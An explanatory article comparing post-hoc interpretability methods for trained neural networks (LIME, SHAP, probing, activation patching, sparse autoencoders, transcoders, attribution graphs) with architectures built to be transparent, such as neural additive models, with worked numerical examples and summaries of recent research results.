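# Explaining existing neural network architectures versus designing transparent ones

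## What separates analysing an architecture from designing one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Neural networks are used to label photographs, translate text, score loan applications and write prose. A training procedure sets the numbers from examples, and the finished network often works well even though nobody, including its makers, can say how. Interpretability research tries to describe what a network computes in terms a person can follow.

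Analysing an architecture means working out what a trained network does. Designing one means fixing the structure, or the constraints on training, in advance so that a person can read the computation directly. Published work usually calls analysis "post-hoc" interpretability, and design "intrinsic" interpretability or interpretability "by design".

### Weights, activations and the transformer

The architecture of a network is the fixed plan of which layers it has, how they connect and which operations they perform. The weights are the numbers set by training. A typical layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each place in that list is a neuron. Unlike the weights, the activations change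 from one input to the next.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps. Each step computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write the result as f_θ(x), a fixed function f that turns an input x into a prediction, with parameters θ already set by earlier data. Newton's law of gravity has the same form, and they see a neural network as different from it only in size. That difference is considerable. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one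 picture.

Large language models use the transformer architecture. It splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each position in the text. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it.

Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes three matrices from the vectors in the stream, the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, and outputs softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)·V. Here d_k is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that sum to 1, called attention weights. Despite their name, attention weights are activations, which the network computes afresh for each text. An MLP is a small ordinary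 network that works on each position separately. Several heads run side by side in every layer, so researchers can switch off one head while the others keep working, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. After the last layer, the network compares the final vector h with a stored vector W_y for each possible token y. The product h·W_y is that token's logit, its score before conversion into a probability.

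Training a model of this kind to predict the next token lowers the average of −log p(next token | tokens before it). This formula has no term for whether a person can follow the steps in between. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the trouble with analysis to this, because analysis methods search for meaningful units that training did not require the model to form. They work at Guide Labs, which builds language models designed to be transparent, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Training does sometimes produce readable structure anyway. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers who inspected older text networks by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But the formula doesn't guarantee that such neurons will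 exist, or that they will cover the behaviour somebody needs explained.

### How researchers came to draw the line

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 tutorial, contrasted post-hoc interpretation of a trained model with building interpretability into the model's structure. A year later, Gilpin and colleagues sorted the field by what an explanation is about. Some explanations concern processing, or why a given input leads to a given output, and others concern representation, or what information the network holds. They compare the first kind to the trace of a running program and the second to a description of its data structures. Their third category is "explanation-producing" systems, whose architectures were chosen to make their behaviour easier to interpret. The first two categories are analysis and the third is design, although they do not present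 the scheme as a two-way split.

*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "post-hoc interpretability analysis", which explains existing models, from "ad-hoc interpretable modeling", which builds interpretable ones ("ad-hoc" here means purpose-built). Fan and colleagues argue that analysis does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but that its explanations are never completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the network in every respect would be the network itself. Gilpin and colleagues had made a similar point, that a list of every operation and parameter would be a complete explanation but nobody could use it. Fan's argument is sound for explanations of a whole network but does not apply to narrower statements. For example, "Setting this input to zero lowers the output by 1" can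 be exactly true of a network with a billion weights.

Other surveys draw nearly the same distinction using different criteria. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call a method passive if it starts from a trained network and active if it changes the architecture or the training process beforehand. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) sorts methods by whether they need permission to modify the network, permission to read its internals, or neither. This division is practical because customers who can only send queries to a company's model cannot redesign it or see its activations, so they can only approximate it from outside.

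In *Interpretable neural networks*, Liu and Xu (2023) distinguish analysis from design by when human knowledge enters. In their "pre-network-design" methods, an engineer turns the steps of a conventional algorithm or physical model into layers. Their "post-network-design" methods attach meaning to a black box afterwards, for example by showing which image regions activate which layer. They conclude that the two suit different tasks, since an equation solver has a theory to build on and an image classifier has none. This holds for the designs they have in mind, which all start from a theory, but less so for design in general, because a builder can also force an image classifier to work through named properties of the object, such as the colour of a bird's wing, without any theory of birds.

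Some authors doubt that neural networks can be transparent by design. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that all work on neural networks must be post-hoc explanation, because the networks are opaque by nature. It relies on Zachary Lipton's widely cited distinction between models that people can understand as they are and post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. More usefully, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) observes that the constraint that makes a model understandable covers all of a decision tree but only one part of most neural designs, where the rest is ordinary dense layers. Calling such a network "intrinsically" interpretable therefore describes only that part, and a reader needs to know which part is meant.

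### Faithfulness

Whichever approach produced it, an explanation is useful as an account of the network only to the extent that it matches the computation that produced the output. The degree of this match is called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its "reasons", choosing random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had no connection with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality.

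They also conclude that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, and that designed models must face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. The sensible question is therefore whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

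The 2026 paper from Guide Labs expresses degree as a number. For an intervention, such as deleting a word or altering an internal variable, Δ is the change in the logit when the researcher runs the altered network, and Δ̂ is the change predicted from the explanation alone. The explanation agrees with the network, within a tolerance ξ, if |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ for every intervention in a stated set. The definition also requires validity, which means that training must have covered the altered states. Otherwise, the experiment measures only how the network behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A very small example shows why it matters to state the set of interventions.

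### One function, explained both ways

Let y = x1·x2, where each input is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a trained network computes this function exactly, and an analyst wants to know what each input contributed at the point (1,1). The obvious method is to remove one input at a time by setting it to 0 and record how far the output drops. Removing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing x2. The two drops sum to 2, although the original output was only 1.

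Both measurements correctly give the effect of removing one input alone. But someone who reads them as shares of the output will predict that removing both inputs lowers it by 2, when it actually drops by 1. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this sort of failure to an assumption behind every heat map of important words or pixels, that the parts of an input contribute independently. A product violates that assumption. One repair is to use the Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over both orders of removal. This gives each input 0.5, so the sum is correct, but 0.5 doesn't describe any actual removal, since each one lowers the output by either 1 or 0.

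A designer instead decides in advance that the model will be a sum, F = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2), with one term per input. Anyone can then read each input's contribution from its term. The average of y is 0.5 when x1 is 1 and 0 when x1 is 0, so the least-squares slope for x1 is 0.5. By symmetry, x2 has the same slope. The constant must be −0.25 for the model's average to match y's overall average of 0.25.

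| x1 | x2 | Target x1·x2 | Best additive fit | Target minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The model −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 is completely readable, but it misses by 0.25 at every point. More training won't help, and neither will a more flexible curve for each input. In any model that adds a separate function of each input, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the values at (0,1) and (1,0). For the target, those totals are 1 and 0. The four errors must account for this difference of 1, so at least one must be 0.25 or larger.

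Adding a term for the pair, f12(x1, x2), removes the error, for example with f12 equal to x1·x2 and every other term equal to zero. The reader now has to check a small two-way table as well as the separate terms, and a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible tables, one for each pair. The same function can also be split into terms in more than one way. Keeping the additive fit and having the pair term add 0.25 when the inputs are equal and subtract 0.25 when they differ produces identical outputs, but x1 then has a slope of 0.5 in its own term instead of no separate effect.

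The analyst's model was perfect, but the description of it failed for one intervention. In the designer's case the error was in the model itself, which was described perfectly but made errors on the data until it became harder to read.

### A test based on the computation path

Timing alone does not settle every case, and Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose a sharper criterion in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the model's output. They also accept hybrid designs, which give up some transparency for capability by letting some information bypass the interpretable parts. The additive model above clearly meets the criterion, because changing f1 changes the prediction. The criterion is harder to apply to the following four cases.

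Attention weights pass the test if it is read literally. They multiply the value vectors, so the output depends on them, and Gilpin and colleagues accordingly list attention networks among their explanation-producing systems. Kadem and Zheng instead class the inspection of attention weights as post-hoc explanation. The disagreement arises because an attention weight is a share in a weighted average of intermediate vectors, but people tend to infer from it how important a word is. In the older attention models that Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues discuss, a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector before attention is applied. Kadem and Zheng also recount 2019 experiments by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace in which attention patterns very different from the original ones could give identical predictions. Changing the weights therefore need not change the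 output, and a test that seems to have a yes-or-no answer may give different results for different inputs.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun. The probe is not part of the network's computation, so deleting it leaves every output unchanged. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers can shift the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the output changes. If it does, they have causal evidence about something on the computation path, but they have still analysed an existing network rather than designed one.

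This exposes a gap in the criterion. Every working neuron in an opaque network lies on the computation path, and altering it can alter the output, yet Gao and colleagues class causal interventions on such neurons as post-hoc. "Interpretable" must therefore mean that the part is readable because of how the builders made the network, before anyone investigates it. Being on the path is necessary for design but not sufficient. The Guide Labs definition of inherent interpretability is stricter. It includes the path requirement, which it calls "nativeness", and adds agreement and validity. It then requires that the human description of each part be accurate and that the described parts account for a stated fraction of the prediction. A neuron picked at random from an ordinary network would satisfy nativeness but fail the description requirement.

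A decision tree with thousands of nodes passes the test if it makes the predictions itself, since every prediction results from the decisions along one branch. A balanced tree of 4,095 nodes puts any single input through only 11 decisions, which a patient person can check. Zhang and colleagues accept that a deep tree is not "simulatable", meaning that nobody could run the whole tree in their head in a reasonable time, but they still call it interpretable. They say the same of the Linux source code. That use of the word is defensible, but it makes passing the test a poor guide to how much work the reader faces. The result also depends on how the tree is used. DeepRED, a method that Gilpin and colleagues describe, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. The tree can be very large and can follow the network closely, but the network still makes the predictions. Used this way, even an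 identical tree belongs to analysis, because it is off the path.

The last case is a network with a standard structure and an extra penalty in its loss that favours interpretability. Zhang and colleagues count this as active, and as the most common form of active method. Liu and Xu put decision-tree regularisation, which uses a penalty to make a network behave more like a decision tree, in their post-design group. The computation path helps to classify these methods because penalties affect it differently. A penalty that drives most weights to zero leaves fewer connections to carry the computation. With decision-tree regularisation, the network still does the computation, and a separate tree describes it well. Both methods are design by timing, since someone chose the constraint before training, but in the tree case the reader still depends on a separate description and has to check how closely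 it follows the network.

### Is mechanistic interpretability a third category?

Since about 2020, much work on trained networks has been called mechanistic interpretability. It tries to reverse-engineer a network by finding the features it represents and the circuits (small sets of parts and connections) that carry out a task. Kadem and Zheng treat it as a field distinct from both design and post-hoc explanation. They argue that a post-hoc method such as SHAP, which computes Shapley values, explains an individual prediction and may reveal nothing about the mechanism, whereas mechanistic researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems and test their answer by intervening. They add that their categories overlap. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* similarly objects that "post-hoc" came into use for explaining specific outputs and fits the study of internal representations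 badly.

An account of how a network does addition is a different kind of knowledge from a heat map over one photograph, and it is much harder to get. The two differ in what researchers explain and what evidence they require, but both start from trained weights, so mechanistic work still counts as analysis. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), itself a contribution to the design side, describes mechanistic interpretability as typically beginning with a trained model and recovering its computation post hoc. Gao and colleagues also class it as post hoc, and they divide post-hoc methods into those that treat the model as a black box and those that look inside it.

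A separate category would also need a boundary, and the word "mechanistic" does not provide a stable one. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it. The narrowest requires a causal claim, a broader one covers any exploration of a model's internals, a third refers to a particular research community, and the loosest covers the whole field of interpretability. Barez and colleagues use a narrow definition that requires both engagement with the internals and causal claims backed by intervention. Even so, they say that models built around named concepts, which are designs, could count as mechanistic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise includes building more easily decomposable models among the tasks of reverse engineering.

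Classifying work on more than one axis handles combinations of design and analysis better than adding a third category does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) record separately whether a method observes or intervenes and whether it applies during or after training. Their table lists probing and sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as a few active features) as post-hoc observation, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, as post-hoc intervention. Under such a scheme, a transformer whose makers forced most of its weights to zero is a designed network, and researchers who then trace its circuits are analysing it.

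## How is a trained network explained as it stands?

The least demanding way to analyse a trained network is to change its input and observe its output. This requires no access to the weights, so the same procedure works on a transformer or a decision tree. Methods that use the architecture can reveal more about the steps between input and output, provided those steps can be separated. In a transformer, only some of these steps can be separated exactly.

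### Methods that ignore the architecture

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods that treat the network f as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies z of one input, runs the network on them and fits a linear model g to the results. The fit minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The slopes of g are the explanation. SHAP estimates Shapley values instead.

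In the earlier example, y = x1·x2 at the point (1,1), suppose LIME uses all four combinations of 0 and 1 and multiplies a copy's weight by w for each value that differs from the original. The slope for each input is then 1/(1 + w). If all four points count equally (w = 1), both slopes are 0.5, as in the additive model a designer would fit. If only near neighbours count (w close to 0), both slopes approach 1. These slopes correctly give the effect of removing one input, but the fitted model g predicts about −1 at (0,0), where the true output is 0. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the analyst defined closeness.

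Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that LIME and SHAP often treat inputs as independent when, in real data, they are strongly correlated. They also report that classifiers of similar accuracy on the same data can receive quite different rankings of important inputs. The methods may not be at fault, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. But neither method can show whether this explains the different rankings, because neither examines how a classifier computes its output.

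### What the transformer's structure gives the analyst

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, started from the fact that every part of a transformer adds its result to the residual stream. They studied small models with attention layers and no MLPs, leaving aside biases and normalisation. In a one-layer model of this kind, the logits for the token after position i are

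logits_i = W_U·W_E·t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U·W_OV^h·W_E·t_j

Here t_j is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token is at position j. W_E turns that token into a vector, and W_U turns a vector into logits. A^h_ij is the attention weight that head h at position i gives to position j. W_OV^h is the product of the head's value and output matrices, which together determine what the head does with the information it moves.

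The first term, the direct path, depends only on the current token, so it can only capture statistics about pairs of tokens, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head. The expansion is exact and needs no extra training, because it only multiplies out what the network already computes.

The attention weights come from a similar product. Before the softmax, a head's score for position j is t_iᵀ·W_Eᵀ·W_QK^h·W_E·t_j, where W_QK^h combines its query and key matrices. Each head therefore reduces to two tables with one entry per pair of tokens. The query-key table determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value table determines how those tokens affect the prediction. If the analyst records the attention weights from one run and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens.

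The tables can be used to predict some of a head's errors. Because the two tables are separate, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found such mistakes frequently. They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied earlier tokens. But the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one table has 2.5 billion entries, and they compare their understanding of the model to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression.

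With two layers of H heads each, the expansion has 1 + 2H + H² terms, since a path can pass through a head in both layers. The paths through two heads contributed little in the two-layer model studied. First-layer heads mattered more for their effect on the second layer's attention scores. A first-layer head marks each position with the token before it, and a second-layer head then attends to positions whose mark matches the current token and copies the tokens there. This mechanism, called an induction head, predicts "Sally" after "Aunt Sally … Aunt". It also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

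The expansion fails at the MLPs. Each MLP neuron applies GeLU, a smooth approximation of ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Applying a non-linear function to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each term and adding the results. Suppose one path delivers 2 to a ReLU neuron and another delivers −1. The neuron outputs 1, but separately the paths would have produced 2 and 0, so there is no exact way to divide the output between them. The expansion is still valid up to the neuron's input, and again from the last MLP's neurons to the logits. However, MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had little success working out what the neurons meant.

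### Probing and patching

Researchers can examine an activation vector h anywhere in the network with a linear probe. The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p matches human labels for a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Researchers can then shift the activations along w to test whether the network uses that property. However, they have to think of the property first and label examples of it.

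Activation patching tests use directly. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" prompt and on a "corrupted" one that changes the answer, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied over from the clean run. If m measures the lead of the correct answer's logit over a wrong one's, the share of the behaviour restored is

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If m is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after patching, then R is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Ablation is a related but cruder method that replaces the activation with zero or another constant.

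The result can depend on which run receives the patch. In a network that computes y = x1·x2, copying x1 = 1 into a run with inputs (0,0) leaves the output at 0, so x1 seems irrelevant, and the same is true of x2. Copying a 0 for either input into a run with inputs (1,1) changes the output from 1 to 0, so each input seems indispensable. If the network computed "x1 or x2" instead, the first patch would change the output and the second would not. Each measurement correctly describes the effect of one intervention, but an analyst who patches in only one direction may badly misjudge a part that works jointly with another or has a backup.

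### Superposition

Neither probing nor patching determines which units to study. Single neurons are the obvious choice, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. An activation vector is then x = Σ a_j·f_j, where the f_j are feature directions and most of the coefficients a_j are zero.

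Three features fit into two neurons if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart: f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and f3 = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither has a single meaning. The dot product of the activation vector x with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature.

| Features active, each by 1 | Reading on f1 | Reading on f2 | Reading on f3 |
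|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| f1 and f2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| f1, f2 and f3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the reading along its own direction is 1, and setting negative readings to zero removes the interference on the other two. When two are active, each of their readings is only 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel, and no method can recover them from x. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

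### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions without labels. Trained on activations collected from the network, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list z is much longer than x, often 16 to 64 times as long. Each entry measures how active one learned feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|z_i|, so the SAE must rebuild the activations while keeping total feature activity low. The popular TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to do so.

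The loss favours short descriptions, which may differ from the true ones. In the example above, f1 + f2 is a vector of length 1. An SAE with the correct directions needs two activities of 1 to rebuild this vector, which incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the SAE has a spare feature pointing along f1 + f2, it can rebuild the vector just as exactly with a penalty of only λ. When the two properties often occur together, training therefore favours a feature for the combination, even if the network never uses the combination as a unit.

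### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the state of one layer, whereas explaining a computation requires the steps between layers. Transcoders supply them by imitating the MLP itself, taking the MLP's input and predicting its output through a few active features. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a team at Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones:

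a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ·x^ℓ), ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ}·a^{ℓ′}

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The vector x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ predicts that layer's MLP output y^ℓ. Training minimises the squared error, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. Substituting ŷ^ℓ for the MLP output at every layer gives a replacement model.

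To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make a local version. They fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run and add back the transcoder's error at each position. The outputs then match the original exactly, and features affect one another linearly. The effect of feature s on feature t is a_s·w_{s→t}, where w_{s→t} is the sum of all the linear paths from what s writes to what t reads. The input to t, before its threshold, is the sum of these effects. This is the same path expansion as before, with transcoder features replacing the neurons that prevented it.

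The effects can be drawn as nodes and arrows, which form an attribution graph. For a prompt asking for the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph contained paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output "DAG". A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the team prunes it. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

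Holding the attention weights fixed means the graph cannot show why the model attended to a particular word. On "Aunt Sally … Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, ran directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". The 2021 method explained that attention step, but in a far smaller network. The team also could not trace the model's refusal of an obfuscated malware request to its source, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

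### How closely replacement models match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A local replacement model is behaviourally faithful on its own prompt by construction, because its error terms make up any difference, so the only doubt is whether its steps match.

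Without those corrections, the match is much less close. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. The 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The team kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder than ordinary text.

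They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. Claims about neighbouring layers are therefore better supported than an explanation that spans the whole network.

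In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined which transcoder features are responsible for the match with the original MLP. They compared how the outputs of the MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3. Features that closely copied a single neuron of the MLP reached about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The comparison covers only small changes, but it is some evidence against the idea that transcoders uncover the model's real units where its neurons are confusing.

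### Features that change with the random seed

If an SAE finds features that the network uses, a second training run should find them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features recurred across seeds.

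Later work shows that the figure depends heavily on the set-up. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small early language model. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied k on a 70-million-parameter model, with three seeds for each setting. The share of features present in all three runs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, most features hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

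Instability matters less if the unstable features do little, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when they removed four times as many as in the comparison with stable features. The unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs seem to differ in the axes the SAEs use to describe that region. An analyst can reasonably trust the region, but a name given to one of those axes depends partly on the random seed.

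### Random networks and simple baselines

A test of an explanation should fail when there is nothing to explain. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. Pythia models are open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then tried to recognise where the features were active from the descriptions. Its scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped.

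The features did differ in later layers, where they responded to a wider range of tokens in trained networks but stayed tied to one or a few in random networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse and that a random network preserves much of this structure, which an SAE may then describe accurately. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against SAEs. A feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, so it scores highly whether or not training produced it.

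Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead. On Gemma-2-2B they compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions, or the patterns that activate them, stayed at or near random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. One of the restrictions still lets the directions change substantially. It keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so the direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction initially at a right angle to it. Even so, the restriction had little effect on the benchmark scores.

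The same team built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE all reached an explained variance of 0.71, where 1 is perfect reconstruction. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and almost all of those were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. An SAE can therefore recover the true features in principle, but good reconstruction doesn't show that it has.

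Simple methods often do at least as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on specific tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE features with carefully tuned ordinary classifiers on a large set of detection tasks and called the advantages reported earlier "illusory". In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data, linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms. However, probes are given labels for the property being tested, so these results show that an SAE is a poor choice when the analyst already knows what to look for. They are weaker evidence about its value for finding properties nobody thought of.

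Raw neurons are a fairer comparison because they need no labels either. After setting weak activations to zero, Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. When they then kept only the strongest neurons and trained a single linear map to correct the layer's output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the layer less well. Transcoders were still clearly better on narrow features. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. It remains uncertain whether the model itself uses a separate unit for each phrase.

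### What interventions can establish

Defenders of analysis can reply that these scores are only proxies, and that the proper test of a claimed mechanism is to intervene on the original network. Some claims have passed this test. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence their graphs assigned and the actual effect on later features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of a group of neuron-like features from Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%, which would not have happened if the features were merely plausible labels.

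Such a result shows that a part matters, but the description of what it does may still be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they at first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". Switching it off during 36 + 59 would fit either label. Telling them apart takes another problem, such as 37 + 58, where the sum also ends in 5 but the numbers being added end in different digits. Their checks were also often coarse. They usually disturbed several features together, looked at the direction of the effect, and reported the layer where it was largest. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) describes current mechanistic methods as approximating faithfulness without enforcing it through their structure.

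The dense models that people use today have already been designed and trained, so analysis is the only way to explain them. A transparent stand-in trained to match one would be a different network. The tools for analysis are becoming easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs of open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training a cross-layer transcoder for the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Because there is no alternative to analysis, an explanation can be useful without being fully accurate. Researchers can use an attribution graph that is wrong in places to choose which of several million possible interventions to try first on the original network.

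## How are networks built around sums, concepts or examples?

An attribution graph can only approximate a model's steps. A designer can avoid this approximation by restricting part of the network to a form that people already know how to read, usually a weighted sum. *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) notes that most of the interpretable image networks it reviews end in a linear combination of learned features and differ mainly in what those features are. The features can be single inputs, named concepts or stored pieces of training images. Problems in interpreting these networks tend to come from features that don't mean what their labels suggest, and rarely from the sum itself.

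### One curve per input

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave every input its own small network and added up the results:

g(E[y]) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fK(xK)

E[y] is the expected output, β is a constant and g is a fixed link function. For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts a probability into log-odds, which can take any value, so the sum of the terms needs no limits. Training fits all the small networks together. Agarwal and colleagues then subtract from each f_i its average over the training data and add that average to β. As a result, f_i(x_i) is the number of points that an input adds or subtracts compared with the average case.

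Since f_i takes only the number x_i as input, a plot of f_i against x_i shows everything that part of the model can do, however many neurons it contains. The K plots and the constant therefore describe the whole model. In a model of credit scores, an applicant with a high score gained points for a long credit history, and an applicant with a low score lost points for frequent use of credit and a heavy instalment burden. Anyone could reproduce either score by looking up one value on each curve and adding these values to the constant.

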